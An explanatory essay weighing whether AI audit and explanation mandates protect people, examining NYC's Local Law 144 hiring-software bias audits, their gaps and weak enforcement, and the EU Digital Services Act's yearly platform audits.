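# Do AI audit and explanation mandates protect people, or only produce paperwork?

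## What audit and explanation mandates require, and the case against them

An audit mandate is a law that requires a company or public body to have an AI system assessed against stated criteria. An explanation mandate requires the company or body to say why a system produced a result, usually to the person affected and sometimes to a user or a regulator. An employer in New York City that screens applicants with hiring software must commission a bias audit of it and publish a summary of the results. A US lender that refuses someone credit must send that person its main reasons, generally no more than four.

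Neither document guarantees that the applicant was considered fairly or that the borrower can act on the reasons. Critics call such laws compliance theater, meaning activity that satisfies a rule's wording without reducing the harm legislators had in mind. Defenders blame weak design and enforcement, and point out that even a poor audit can reveal a problem. The dispute is older than AI, and much of the evidence on both sides comes from accounting, employment law and environmental inspection.

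### Who audits, and what an auditor can see

An audit assesses a system or an organization against stated criteria to hold someone accountable. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of how other industries organize audits, distinguishes audits from impact assessments on this basis. An impact assessment is a more open-ended inquiry into what a system might do to people, and the organization responsible for the system normally runs it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, because the people who rely on it need something to act on.

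In a first-party audit, the company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, it pays a contractor to do so. A third-party audit is done by an outsider with no contract with the company, such as a journalist, an academic or a regulator. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people in and around the field, gives examples of each. Amazon dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. HireVue, which sells candidate-screening software, paid the consultancy ORCAA for an audit, then drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and for making readers sign a nondisclosure agreement before seeing the report. The news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS, a score US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

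A statute that demands an "external" audit may do little to ensure the auditor's independence from the party being assessed, because such labels are used loosely. Raji and colleagues follow a convention in which a hired outside firm can count as "third party". Pymetrics, another screening company, marketed an audit as third-party although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Requiring a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements, may not ensure independence either. The EU's AI Act prescribes one for high-risk systems. Depending on the system, the provider either runs its own checks or goes to a notified body, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes as an independent organization that a member state designates for the purpose.

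Access varies as much as independence does. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels:

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access reveals some internal information, for instance the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor train it further to look for dormant abilities.
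- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results.

The last item is separate from the others, because an auditor can have every weight in a model and still know nothing about the data behind it. Casper and colleagues warn that outputs alone can mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer that knows the test cases can adjust the answers to them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as a legal minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model, and suits software that an auditor can query repeatedly. These views can both be right, since black-box access is a sensible minimum but audits will miss some problems if the law requires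 nothing more.

### What an explanation is, and what it is for

Auditors can test a system even if nobody can explain it. Explanation mandates are mainly for people who have just lost a job or a loan and cannot run such tests themselves.

The word "explanation" is used for two different things. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, because it is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each result. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied afterwards to a model too complicated or too secret to follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a complete interpretable model. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

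One popular type of post-hoc explanation is the counterfactual, which states a change to the inputs that would have reversed the result, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified." A post-hoc explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what drove the output. It can sound sensible, and even predict the model's answers well, without being faithful.

Lawmakers want explanations for several purposes. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), the US credit rule was meant to let consumers fix errors or improve their credit, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. Other rules aim to provide redress for people who are harmed, or to support oversight by regulators. Each purpose requires different information. To correct an error, a borrower needs to see the data the lender relied on. To contest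 a decision, she needs the actual reasons for it, and to do better next time, she needs to know which changes would help. A regulator looks for patterns across thousands of decisions, which a letter to one borrower can't show.

### The charge of symbolic compliance

The broadest attack on audits came from accounting. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power, of the London School of Economics, described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from medical audits to teaching audits, and traced it to political demands for accountability. He had already called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". Organizations reorganize to produce records that an auditor can check, and the records can improve while the work stays the same. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* examines why audit requirements keep growing even though both academics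 and practitioners criticize them. The legitimacy that audits confer helps explain why organizations adopt them even when their efficacy is doubtful, but it explains less well why the practice persists and grows under criticism.

Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, lists weaknesses that critics found in the book, including its focus on the UK and its "sampling on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome under study. Cases chosen that way can show that audits sometimes turn into ritual, with better records but no better work, but they can't show how often this happens.

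The sociologist Lauren Edelman provided more systematic evidence from American employment law. Her 1992 and 1999 articles, which Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarizes, showed that employers responded to civil rights legislation in many ways, and that the responses that spread were those that visibly signaled effort. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues extended the analysis to the courts. Grievance procedures and antiharassment policies became symbols of compliance inside organizations, and then shaped judges' idea of what compliance was. They call this process, in which the regulated parties end up defining what the regulation means, legal endogeneity.

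Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) tested the consequences in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, using a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred from the mere presence of these structures that the employer had not discriminated. This kind of regression cannot rule out that those employers also had better cases, and court outcomes do not measure discrimination at work. Still, the finding shows why a symbolic structure can hurt the case of the person suing. Edelman (2016) brought the research together in the book *Working Law*. Of the book's reviews, *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) cautions that the managerial version of a law is not always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be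 effective.

Goodman and Trehu (2023) applied the critique to AI in *Algorithmic Auditing*, a law-review version of the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. Audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, means using a weak audit to make a harmful or untested system look safe or lawful. Most of their examples come from neighboring fields. After privacy violations, the US Federal Trade Commission often requires a company to obtain outside assessments, which measure the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance during a period when several courts had ruled against it, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

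Meta's 2020 civil rights audit went wrong for a different reason, which was that nothing obliged the company to act on it. Capture was hardly the problem, since the auditors published 89 pages of severe criticism even though Meta had commissioned the audit. Meta promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them. Laura Murphy, one of the auditors, later wrote that the audit had produced important tangible results and that the company's subsequent crisis had overshadowed them.

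### The case for better-designed audits

Raji and colleagues concede much of this. They expect little accountability from audits alone, and they think that when an organization picks and pays its auditor, sets the scope and controls access, the audit may function no differently from a first-party audit. They claim that an audit system's design determines its results. They compare thirteen existing systems, including those for financial statements, organic food and nursing homes, on five features: how the system selects targets and sets the scope, how independent the auditor is, what the auditor may see, what professional standards apply, and what has to happen after the report.

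The strongest evidence concerns auditors' independence. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones. Emissions-testing stations with more chances to sell a customer other services were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. A two-year randomized trial found that environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firm they audited. Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or a central fund should pay them, and that a board like the one Congress created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed should oversee them. They are less sure about forcing companies to change auditors regularly, because a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but lacks the previous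 auditor's knowledge of the firm.

They recommend that audits have a precise scope. "Does this advertising platform violate the disparate treatment provisions of the Fair Housing Act?" is a better audit question than "Is there bias?" because the law already defines a violation. Every system in their comparison gives auditors some way to get confidential information. Outsiders who study AI products have often had to work without such access and at legal risk. Researchers at New York University who examined Facebook's delivery of ads, for example, received a cease-and-desist order.

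These lessons may carry over only partly to AI, because an emissions inspector has a limit to test against and AI auditors often lack an equivalent. A harder problem, drawn from Edelman's work, is that if companies help define what compliance means, they will also help define "independent" and "access", and a strong statute may weaken in use. Her critique and the defense of audits rest on mostly the same facts but differ on whether legislatures can write demanding terms and then keep them. Clear criteria should help, because ambiguity lets organizations substitute symbolic compliance for real compliance.

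### The case for replacing explanation

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects in principle to post-hoc explanations. She argues that an explanation that matched a model in every case would be equivalent to the model and could replace it, so any explanation used alongside the original must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads one reader in ten, who has no way to tell.

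An explanation model can also match the original's outputs and still misdescribe how it works, because two models can produce the same outputs from different factors. ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which correlate with race, and not on race itself. Her objection does not affect ProPublica's audit finding, a gap in error rates. That finding was better supported than the explanation because it came from comparing scores with what defendants went on to do, and did not depend on how COMPAS calculated them.

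Rudin proposes to stop using opaque models where simpler ones do as well. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule model above was about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. She suggests banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists or, more mildly, creating a duty to report how accurate the interpretable alternative is. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the proposed ban but puts the burden of proof on the deployer, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions.

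The argument is strongest for structured records with meaningful entries, such as age or debts. Rudin grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, where interpretability is also much harder to define. She also grants that good interpretable models take more labor and expertise to build.

Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, are less optimistic about simple models because they think systems with more variables typically perform better, which implies a trade-off that Rudin calls a myth. They distrust explanation for another reason, which is that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. A right to an explanation therefore risks a "transparency fallacy", which their *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) describes as an illusion of remedy. The right also belongs to individuals, while algorithms tend to harm groups. And simplified explanations discard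 unusual cases, although the people who ask for an explanation may well be the ones with unusual cases. Edwards and Veale admit that nobody had tested this last point. They would put more effort into building better systems from the start and letting regulators and civil society groups review whole systems for accuracy and bias.

One reply to both arguments is that a duty to explain may change which models companies build, before anyone reads an explanation. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* reports that the US credit rule has made lenders cautious and may have pushed them toward interpretable models. If it has, the kind of mandate Rudin criticizes has achieved part of what she wants.

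### Five questions for any mandate

Whether a particular law protects people or only produces paperwork depends on facts that an observer can look up or measure.

1. Who is covered? A duty may be strict and still reach few people, for example if it applies only to decisions that a machine makes entirely alone.
2. Does the test measure the harm? An audit can report a ratio accurately while the injury lies somewhere else, such as in a product that does not work for anyone.
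3. Can the audited party shape the result? It may do so by choosing and paying the auditor, by limiting access, or by deciding what the public gets to read. For explanations, the equivalent is a company's freedom to choose which reasons it gives.
4. What follows from a bad result? Possible answers include a fine, a forced correction, a right of appeal, or nothing.
5. Did outcomes change? This means changes in the system or in what happened to the people subject to it, which the number of reports filed does not reveal.

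## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce the world's first law requiring bias audits of commercial AI systems. The law, which the City Council passed in 2021 as *Local Law 144*, covers software that employers use to screen applicants for jobs and employees for promotion. Employers must publish their audit results so that outsiders can check them, and two groups of researchers have. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how well the city was enforcing the law.

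### What an employer has to do

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". These tools use machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this definition in 2023. Under *§ 5-300 Definitions* in the Rules of the City of New York, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

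The same software can therefore fall under the law at one company and outside it at another. If an employer gives a software score the same weight as an interview and a work sample, the score doesn't outweigh either one, so the employer needs no audit. The employer makes this judgment itself, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge it.

An employer that does use a covered tool has four duties:

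1. It must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, and get a new audit every year while it keeps using the tool.
2. It must publish a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date when it began using the tool.
3. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must notify applicants who live in the city and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.
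4. If an applicant asks in writing, it must describe the data that the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them, unless its website already does so.

The notice requirement gives applicants limited protection. An employer can meet it with a general statement on its careers page, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers about the law. The statute lets an applicant request another selection process, but the employer can refuse unless some other law, such as one on disability, requires an alternative. The law firm DLA Piper therefore overstates the provision when it describes a right to "opt out" of the software in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

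The city's definition of an independent auditor excludes anyone who helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The employer or the vendor may still choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that Raji and colleagues thought most likely to produce lenient audits. DCWP doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counted as a new violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The total could be higher for an employer that also failed to send notices, since those failures are separate violations under the statute.

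Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for an audit and no penalty for a bad result. DCWP tells employers that the law does not require "any specific actions" in response to an audit. The city's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women score above the median at one-third the rate of the top group. The hypothetical employer in this example has met the requirements of Local Law 144 and can keep using the tool. Employers must still obey the federal, state and city laws against discrimination, which other agencies enforce.

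### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates a rate for each group. If the software selects applicants, the rate is the share of the group that moves forward, called the selection rate. If it sorts applicants into categories, such as leadership styles, the rate is the share of the group in each category. If it scores applicants, the rate is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample, called the scoring rate. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, such as Black women.

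Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, calls this four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". Courts do not treat it as the definition of discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not mention it, but employers and vendors still aim for at least 0.8 to avoid scrutiny.

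The calculation can mislead when applicants have not stated their sex or race. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job, of whom 400 say they are men, 400 say they are women and 200 do not say. The software selects 200 of the men (50%) and 180 of the women (45%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 divided by 0.50, or 0.90. It also selects 80 of the other 200 (40%), but the auditor must leave that group out of the calculation and only has to report how many people are in it.

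Suppose the 200 are 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of the 80 the software selected are men. The software has then selected 260 of 500 men (52%) and 200 of 500 women (40%), a ratio of 0.77. If the 80 were instead 40 men and 40 women, the ratio would be 0.92. A reader of the published summary can't tell which happened.

A bias audit of scoring software can mislead even when the data are complete. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. The employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, of whom 75 are men and 25 are women. A man's chance of an interview is then 15% and a woman's is 5%, so the ratio for interviews is 0.33. This can happen if the women's scores cluster near the middle while the men's are more spread out.

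| What the auditor counts | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, known sex only | 200 of 400 | 180 of 400 | 0.90 |
| Selected, including the unknowns | 260 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.77 |
| Scored above the median | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 1.00 |
| Interviewed | 75 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 0.33 |

The city adopted the median despite a warning about this problem. In January 2023 Holistic AI, which went on to perform many of these audits, commented that certain distributions of scores could make the metric misleading. Its comment appears on DCWP's page for the proposed rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

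A low ratio may also mean little when a group is small. Another sample audit, in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, covers more than 2,500 applicants and has one ratio below 0.8, for Native American women. The software selected seven of the 17. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. The rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and rate. That prevents some false alarms, but the smallest groups often get no ratio.

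The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not age, disability or pregnancy. The EEOC's first settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. Local Law 144 would not have required an audit to test for age bias.

### Few employers publish an audit

Wright and colleagues checked for compliance as a job applicant would. About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites for audit reports and notices. They found reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

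Wright and colleagues call the situation of the other 95% "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can find no evidence that they complied but also can't establish that they broke the law. An employer that published nothing might not use such software, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that its software fell outside the definition. It might also have still been looking for an auditor, since the auditing industry was new. Some employers may have sent their notices by email or put their reports where the students did not find them. Others might have done the audit but kept the results private to reduce their legal risk.

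The law's incentives are weak because an employer with a poor audit result has a financial reason not to publish it, while one with a good result has little reason to withhold it. A published impact ratio below 0.8 could draw the attention of the EEOC or a plaintiff's lawyer, and no federal agency has promised to spare employers who publish under a local law. A discrimination suit can cost much more than the city's penalties.

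Wright and colleagues collected 386 ratios that employers had published, and 96% were above 0.8. Hiring software may really perform that well, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. The published reports don't show which is true.

Wright and colleagues also question how much a job seeker can do with the information. The idea behind the law is that applicants will avoid unfair tools and employers will then look for fairer ones. But no law requires employers to report how biased their human reviewers are, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 for the software doesn't know whether a person would have treated her better.

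### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. The researchers collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, because a report may cover several tools or jobs. DCWP keeps no public collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers and auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, leaving the earlier results only to people who had saved a copy. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies reportedly use software to track applicants. Such software often includes automated screening, but not always of the kind the law covers.

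At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the 96% in the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by combinations of the two as separate sets of results, and 23% of these sets had a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants fell below four-fifths of the rate for a group of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern, and some of their low ratios may be due to chance, as can happen with only 17 applicants.

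So the audits did report disparities. They are less convincing when they report none, mostly because of missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much missing data could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. If the software selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and *x* people have missing data, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). In the first example above, the women's rate could be from 180/600 to 380/600. Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives a ratio between 0.60 and 1.27.

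On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants can't all be Asian in one calculation and all white in the next. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The gap between the two results shows how little anyone can infer from a ratio when much of the data is missing. Gerchick and colleagues propose that auditors also report how the software treated people who did not disclose their race or sex, which the city does not require. DCWP forbids auditors to guess the missing data, for example with software that infers race.

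Many reports also had defects. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires, and in 62% they could not tell which job the audit was about. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it divides each group's result by that of the best-performing group. Applicants are unlikely to understand the results when even professional auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

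Some companies nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions from the audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its screening features, though the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit from that firm in which a tool had failed.

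### Choosing the data

An employer can influence its audit result by choosing which data to give the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues mention the term "discrimination-hacking" for selecting the data or the model that gives the most flattering figures. They compare it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one produces a statistically significant result.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lets an employer limit the audit data to a certain period or region, as long as the audit explains why. If a tool's impact ratio was 0.75 in the spring and 0.90 in the fall, an employer with a plausible reason could submit only the fall data. The employer wouldn't need to lie to the auditor, and every number in the published summary would be correct.

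Employers may also pool their data with those of other companies that use the same software, even if the companies hired for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling gives the auditor more applicants, which matters for small groups, but the average can hide a bad result at one company. It can also hide differences in how companies use the software, because each sets its own threshold for who advances. Gerchick and colleagues found reports on the websites of the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington that seemed to contain results from the same analyses of tools sold by HireVue. Readers could seldom tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

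If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. DCWP has set no requirements for test data and no threshold for statistical significance, and other audit standards are weakened by similarly loose wording. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some of them, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favor no group except by chance, so such an audit will tend to produce reassuring ratios even if the real software is biased.

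None of this proves that employers chose their data to look good. Gerchick and colleagues note that auditors told other researchers they worried about cherry-picking, and that employers varied widely in which data they used from one year to the next. Some 2024 reports seemed to reuse the data from 2023. There may be innocent reasons, such as a hiring freeze, but the public can't distinguish an innocent choice from a strategic one, and nobody is legally responsible for finding out.

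### How the city enforced the law

The State Comptroller's auditors examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one instance of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and conducted the HireVue audits above, so their firm has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

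In this comparison, two public bodies with the same documents came to very different conclusions. The violations were only potential, and one company may have had several, so 17 of the 32 companies did not necessarily break the law. DLA Piper reports that DCWP assessed potential violations without using its formal workbook for such investigations or consulting the city's technology office, although both were available.

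DCWP also chose its sample poorly. It took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The lists left out employers that had published nothing, where the more serious violations would presumably be.

DCWP relied on complaints for those employers, and the complaint system barely worked. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The website did not explain how to complain about hiring software either.

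Even a working hotline might not have helped much. DCWP asks people to give the tool's name and type and explain the suspected violation, but applicants are unlikely to know a tool was used if the employer has published nothing and sent no notice. A complaint system therefore works worst against the employers that comply least. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance, but an agency that waits for complaints would see little evidence even if noncompliance were widespread.

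Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. The statute partly supports the Comptroller's view, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations and contains no requirement that someone complain first. DCWP's own explanation was a shortage of resources.

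### The defense of the law, and what changed in 2026

Defenders of the law can point out that nearly all of this criticism depends on documents the law forced employers to publish. Gerchick and colleagues learned from the audits that a company had tested its hiring software with random numbers, which an outsider had no practical way to discover before 2023. The Comptroller's staff could check DCWP's work because employers had posted their results. Most of the defects can also be fixed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the agency before using a tool, that the agency keep a public collection, and that auditors measure disparities at the thresholds employers use.

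The comparison with human screening also favors the law, or at least the software. One public commenter on the draft rules pointed out that a recruiter may reject a résumé after ten seconds and leave no record of why. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, and argued that the ten-day notice period would delay urgent hiring. At that volume, an employer will use some quick screening method, and software leaves records that an auditor can examine.

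A published ratio may also help someone who sues. Local Law 144 doesn't create a right to sue over a missing audit, but it preserves applicants' existing rights to sue. Under the disparate-impact provisions of federal civil rights law, an employer can be liable for a practice that creates an unfair barrier for one group, regardless of intent. Plaintiffs normally have to get the relevant numbers from the employer, but here the employer has already published them. However, a pooled ratio may be weak evidence about the employer being sued. An employer with a good ratio could also present its audit as proof of good faith, much as the employers in Edelman's research benefited from having grievance procedures.

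The federal part of this argument has become less secure. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact protections. Burrows considers traditional civil rights law one of the few tools available against biased hiring software until Congress passes a new law. The city's own human rights law still applies, and the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces it.

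The law may also have worked by discouraging some employers from using the software. An employer that expects a bad ratio can drop the tool and avoid both the audit and the publicity. Outsiders couldn't detect this effect, because an employer that has dropped its tool looks the same to them as one that never had a tool or is hiding one. For the same reason, Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring.

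The strongest reason to expect better results is that the city has promised to enforce the law more seriously. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to fix how it handles complaints, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and sometimes interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. Although DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, these refusals are important because employers that disclose nothing will still mostly avoid scrutiny.

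DCWP's leadership and resources changed in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients from November, describes a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions among his early priorities, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws. A more active agency could reverse the refusals of 2025 without new legislation.

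The requirements seem to be the same as in 2023. In an archived copy from July 2026, DCWP's page for the rules still listed only the version that took effect on July 5, 2023. In August, DCWP's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment. New York's council did pass *Local Law 25* (2026), which orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

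## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 European Union law on how online services handle illegal content, advertising, recommendations and user safety, requires the largest services to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have obeyed the law. The DSA lets the auditor demand a platform's internal data, test its computer systems, question its staff and visit its offices, whereas an auditor of hiring software in New York sees the data that the employer or vendor hands over. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services and can fine them.

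The duty applies to services that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. The first 19 included Facebook, TikTok, Amazon, Google Search and Wikipedia. According to *Digital Services Act*, a running summary of the law (Peers, 2026), the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. The Commission's powers over AI models themselves come from the AI Act. Smaller platforms have some of the same duties but don't need an audit.

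### What Article 37 requires

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as employers and vendors do in New York, but the DSA restricts the choice more. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the first audit reports, lists the main limits. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It also needs expertise in risk management and the relevant technology, which leaves few firms to choose from. The platform is still the auditor's customer, and that relationship made environmental auditors less accurate in the randomized trial mentioned earlier.

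The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The auditor considers each of the platform's duties separately and reaches one of three conclusions:

- Positive means that the platform complied.
- Positive with comments means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the platform set for itself.
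- Negative means that it did not comply.

An auditor that can't reach any of these conclusions with enough confidence must explain why. Auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion, a term from accounting. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any single conclusion is negative.

"Enough confidence" here means reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of certainty that the platform complied. The usual alternative, limited assurance, requires only that the auditor find no evidence of a serious error. Zornetta points out that auditors have rarely had to give reasonable assurance about anything as hard to measure as a platform's conduct.

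If the opinion is not positive, the platform has one month to write an implementation report. It can reject the auditor's recommendations, but it must justify this and describe what it will do instead. CCIA Europe (2023), a technology trade association, asked the Commission to make clear that platforms "retain discretion" over how they respond. A negative opinion carries no penalty of its own. The Commission can use the audit as background, but it must establish a violation itself before imposing a fine.

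### Methods from accounting

Most auditors in the first round followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than historical financial statements. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, describe the five ways of gathering evidence that it takes from financial auditing:

1. Inspection: the auditor examines documents, settings or samples of code.
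2. Observation: the auditor watches someone carry out a procedure.
3. Inquiry: the auditor asks managers and other knowledgeable people.
4. Confirmation: the auditor gets supporting evidence directly from an outside party.
5. Re-performance: the auditor carries out the procedure independently.

These methods work well for a company's payment controls. If the accounting software requires two signatures on large payments in March, it will probably still require them in April unless someone changes it. A recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees, keeps changing because it learns from new data and the platform continually runs experiments on it. An auditor might turn off personalization, see different videos and conclude that the setting works, but that test is weak evidence of what a user will see three weeks later.

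KPMG ran into this problem at TikTok. It could not get enough evidence about all the changes to TikTok's recommender systems, so it could not determine whether users' settings had worked throughout the audit period.

A brief check can also miss a flaw that any regular user would notice. The DSA requires large platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user. Holznagel reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that campaign groups had criticized Facebook's version because it was not "sticky", meaning that the user's choice does not last. An auditor who looks for the option on a single day will find it, but may not see that the choice later lapses. EY, Facebook's auditor, did not mention this as a problem.

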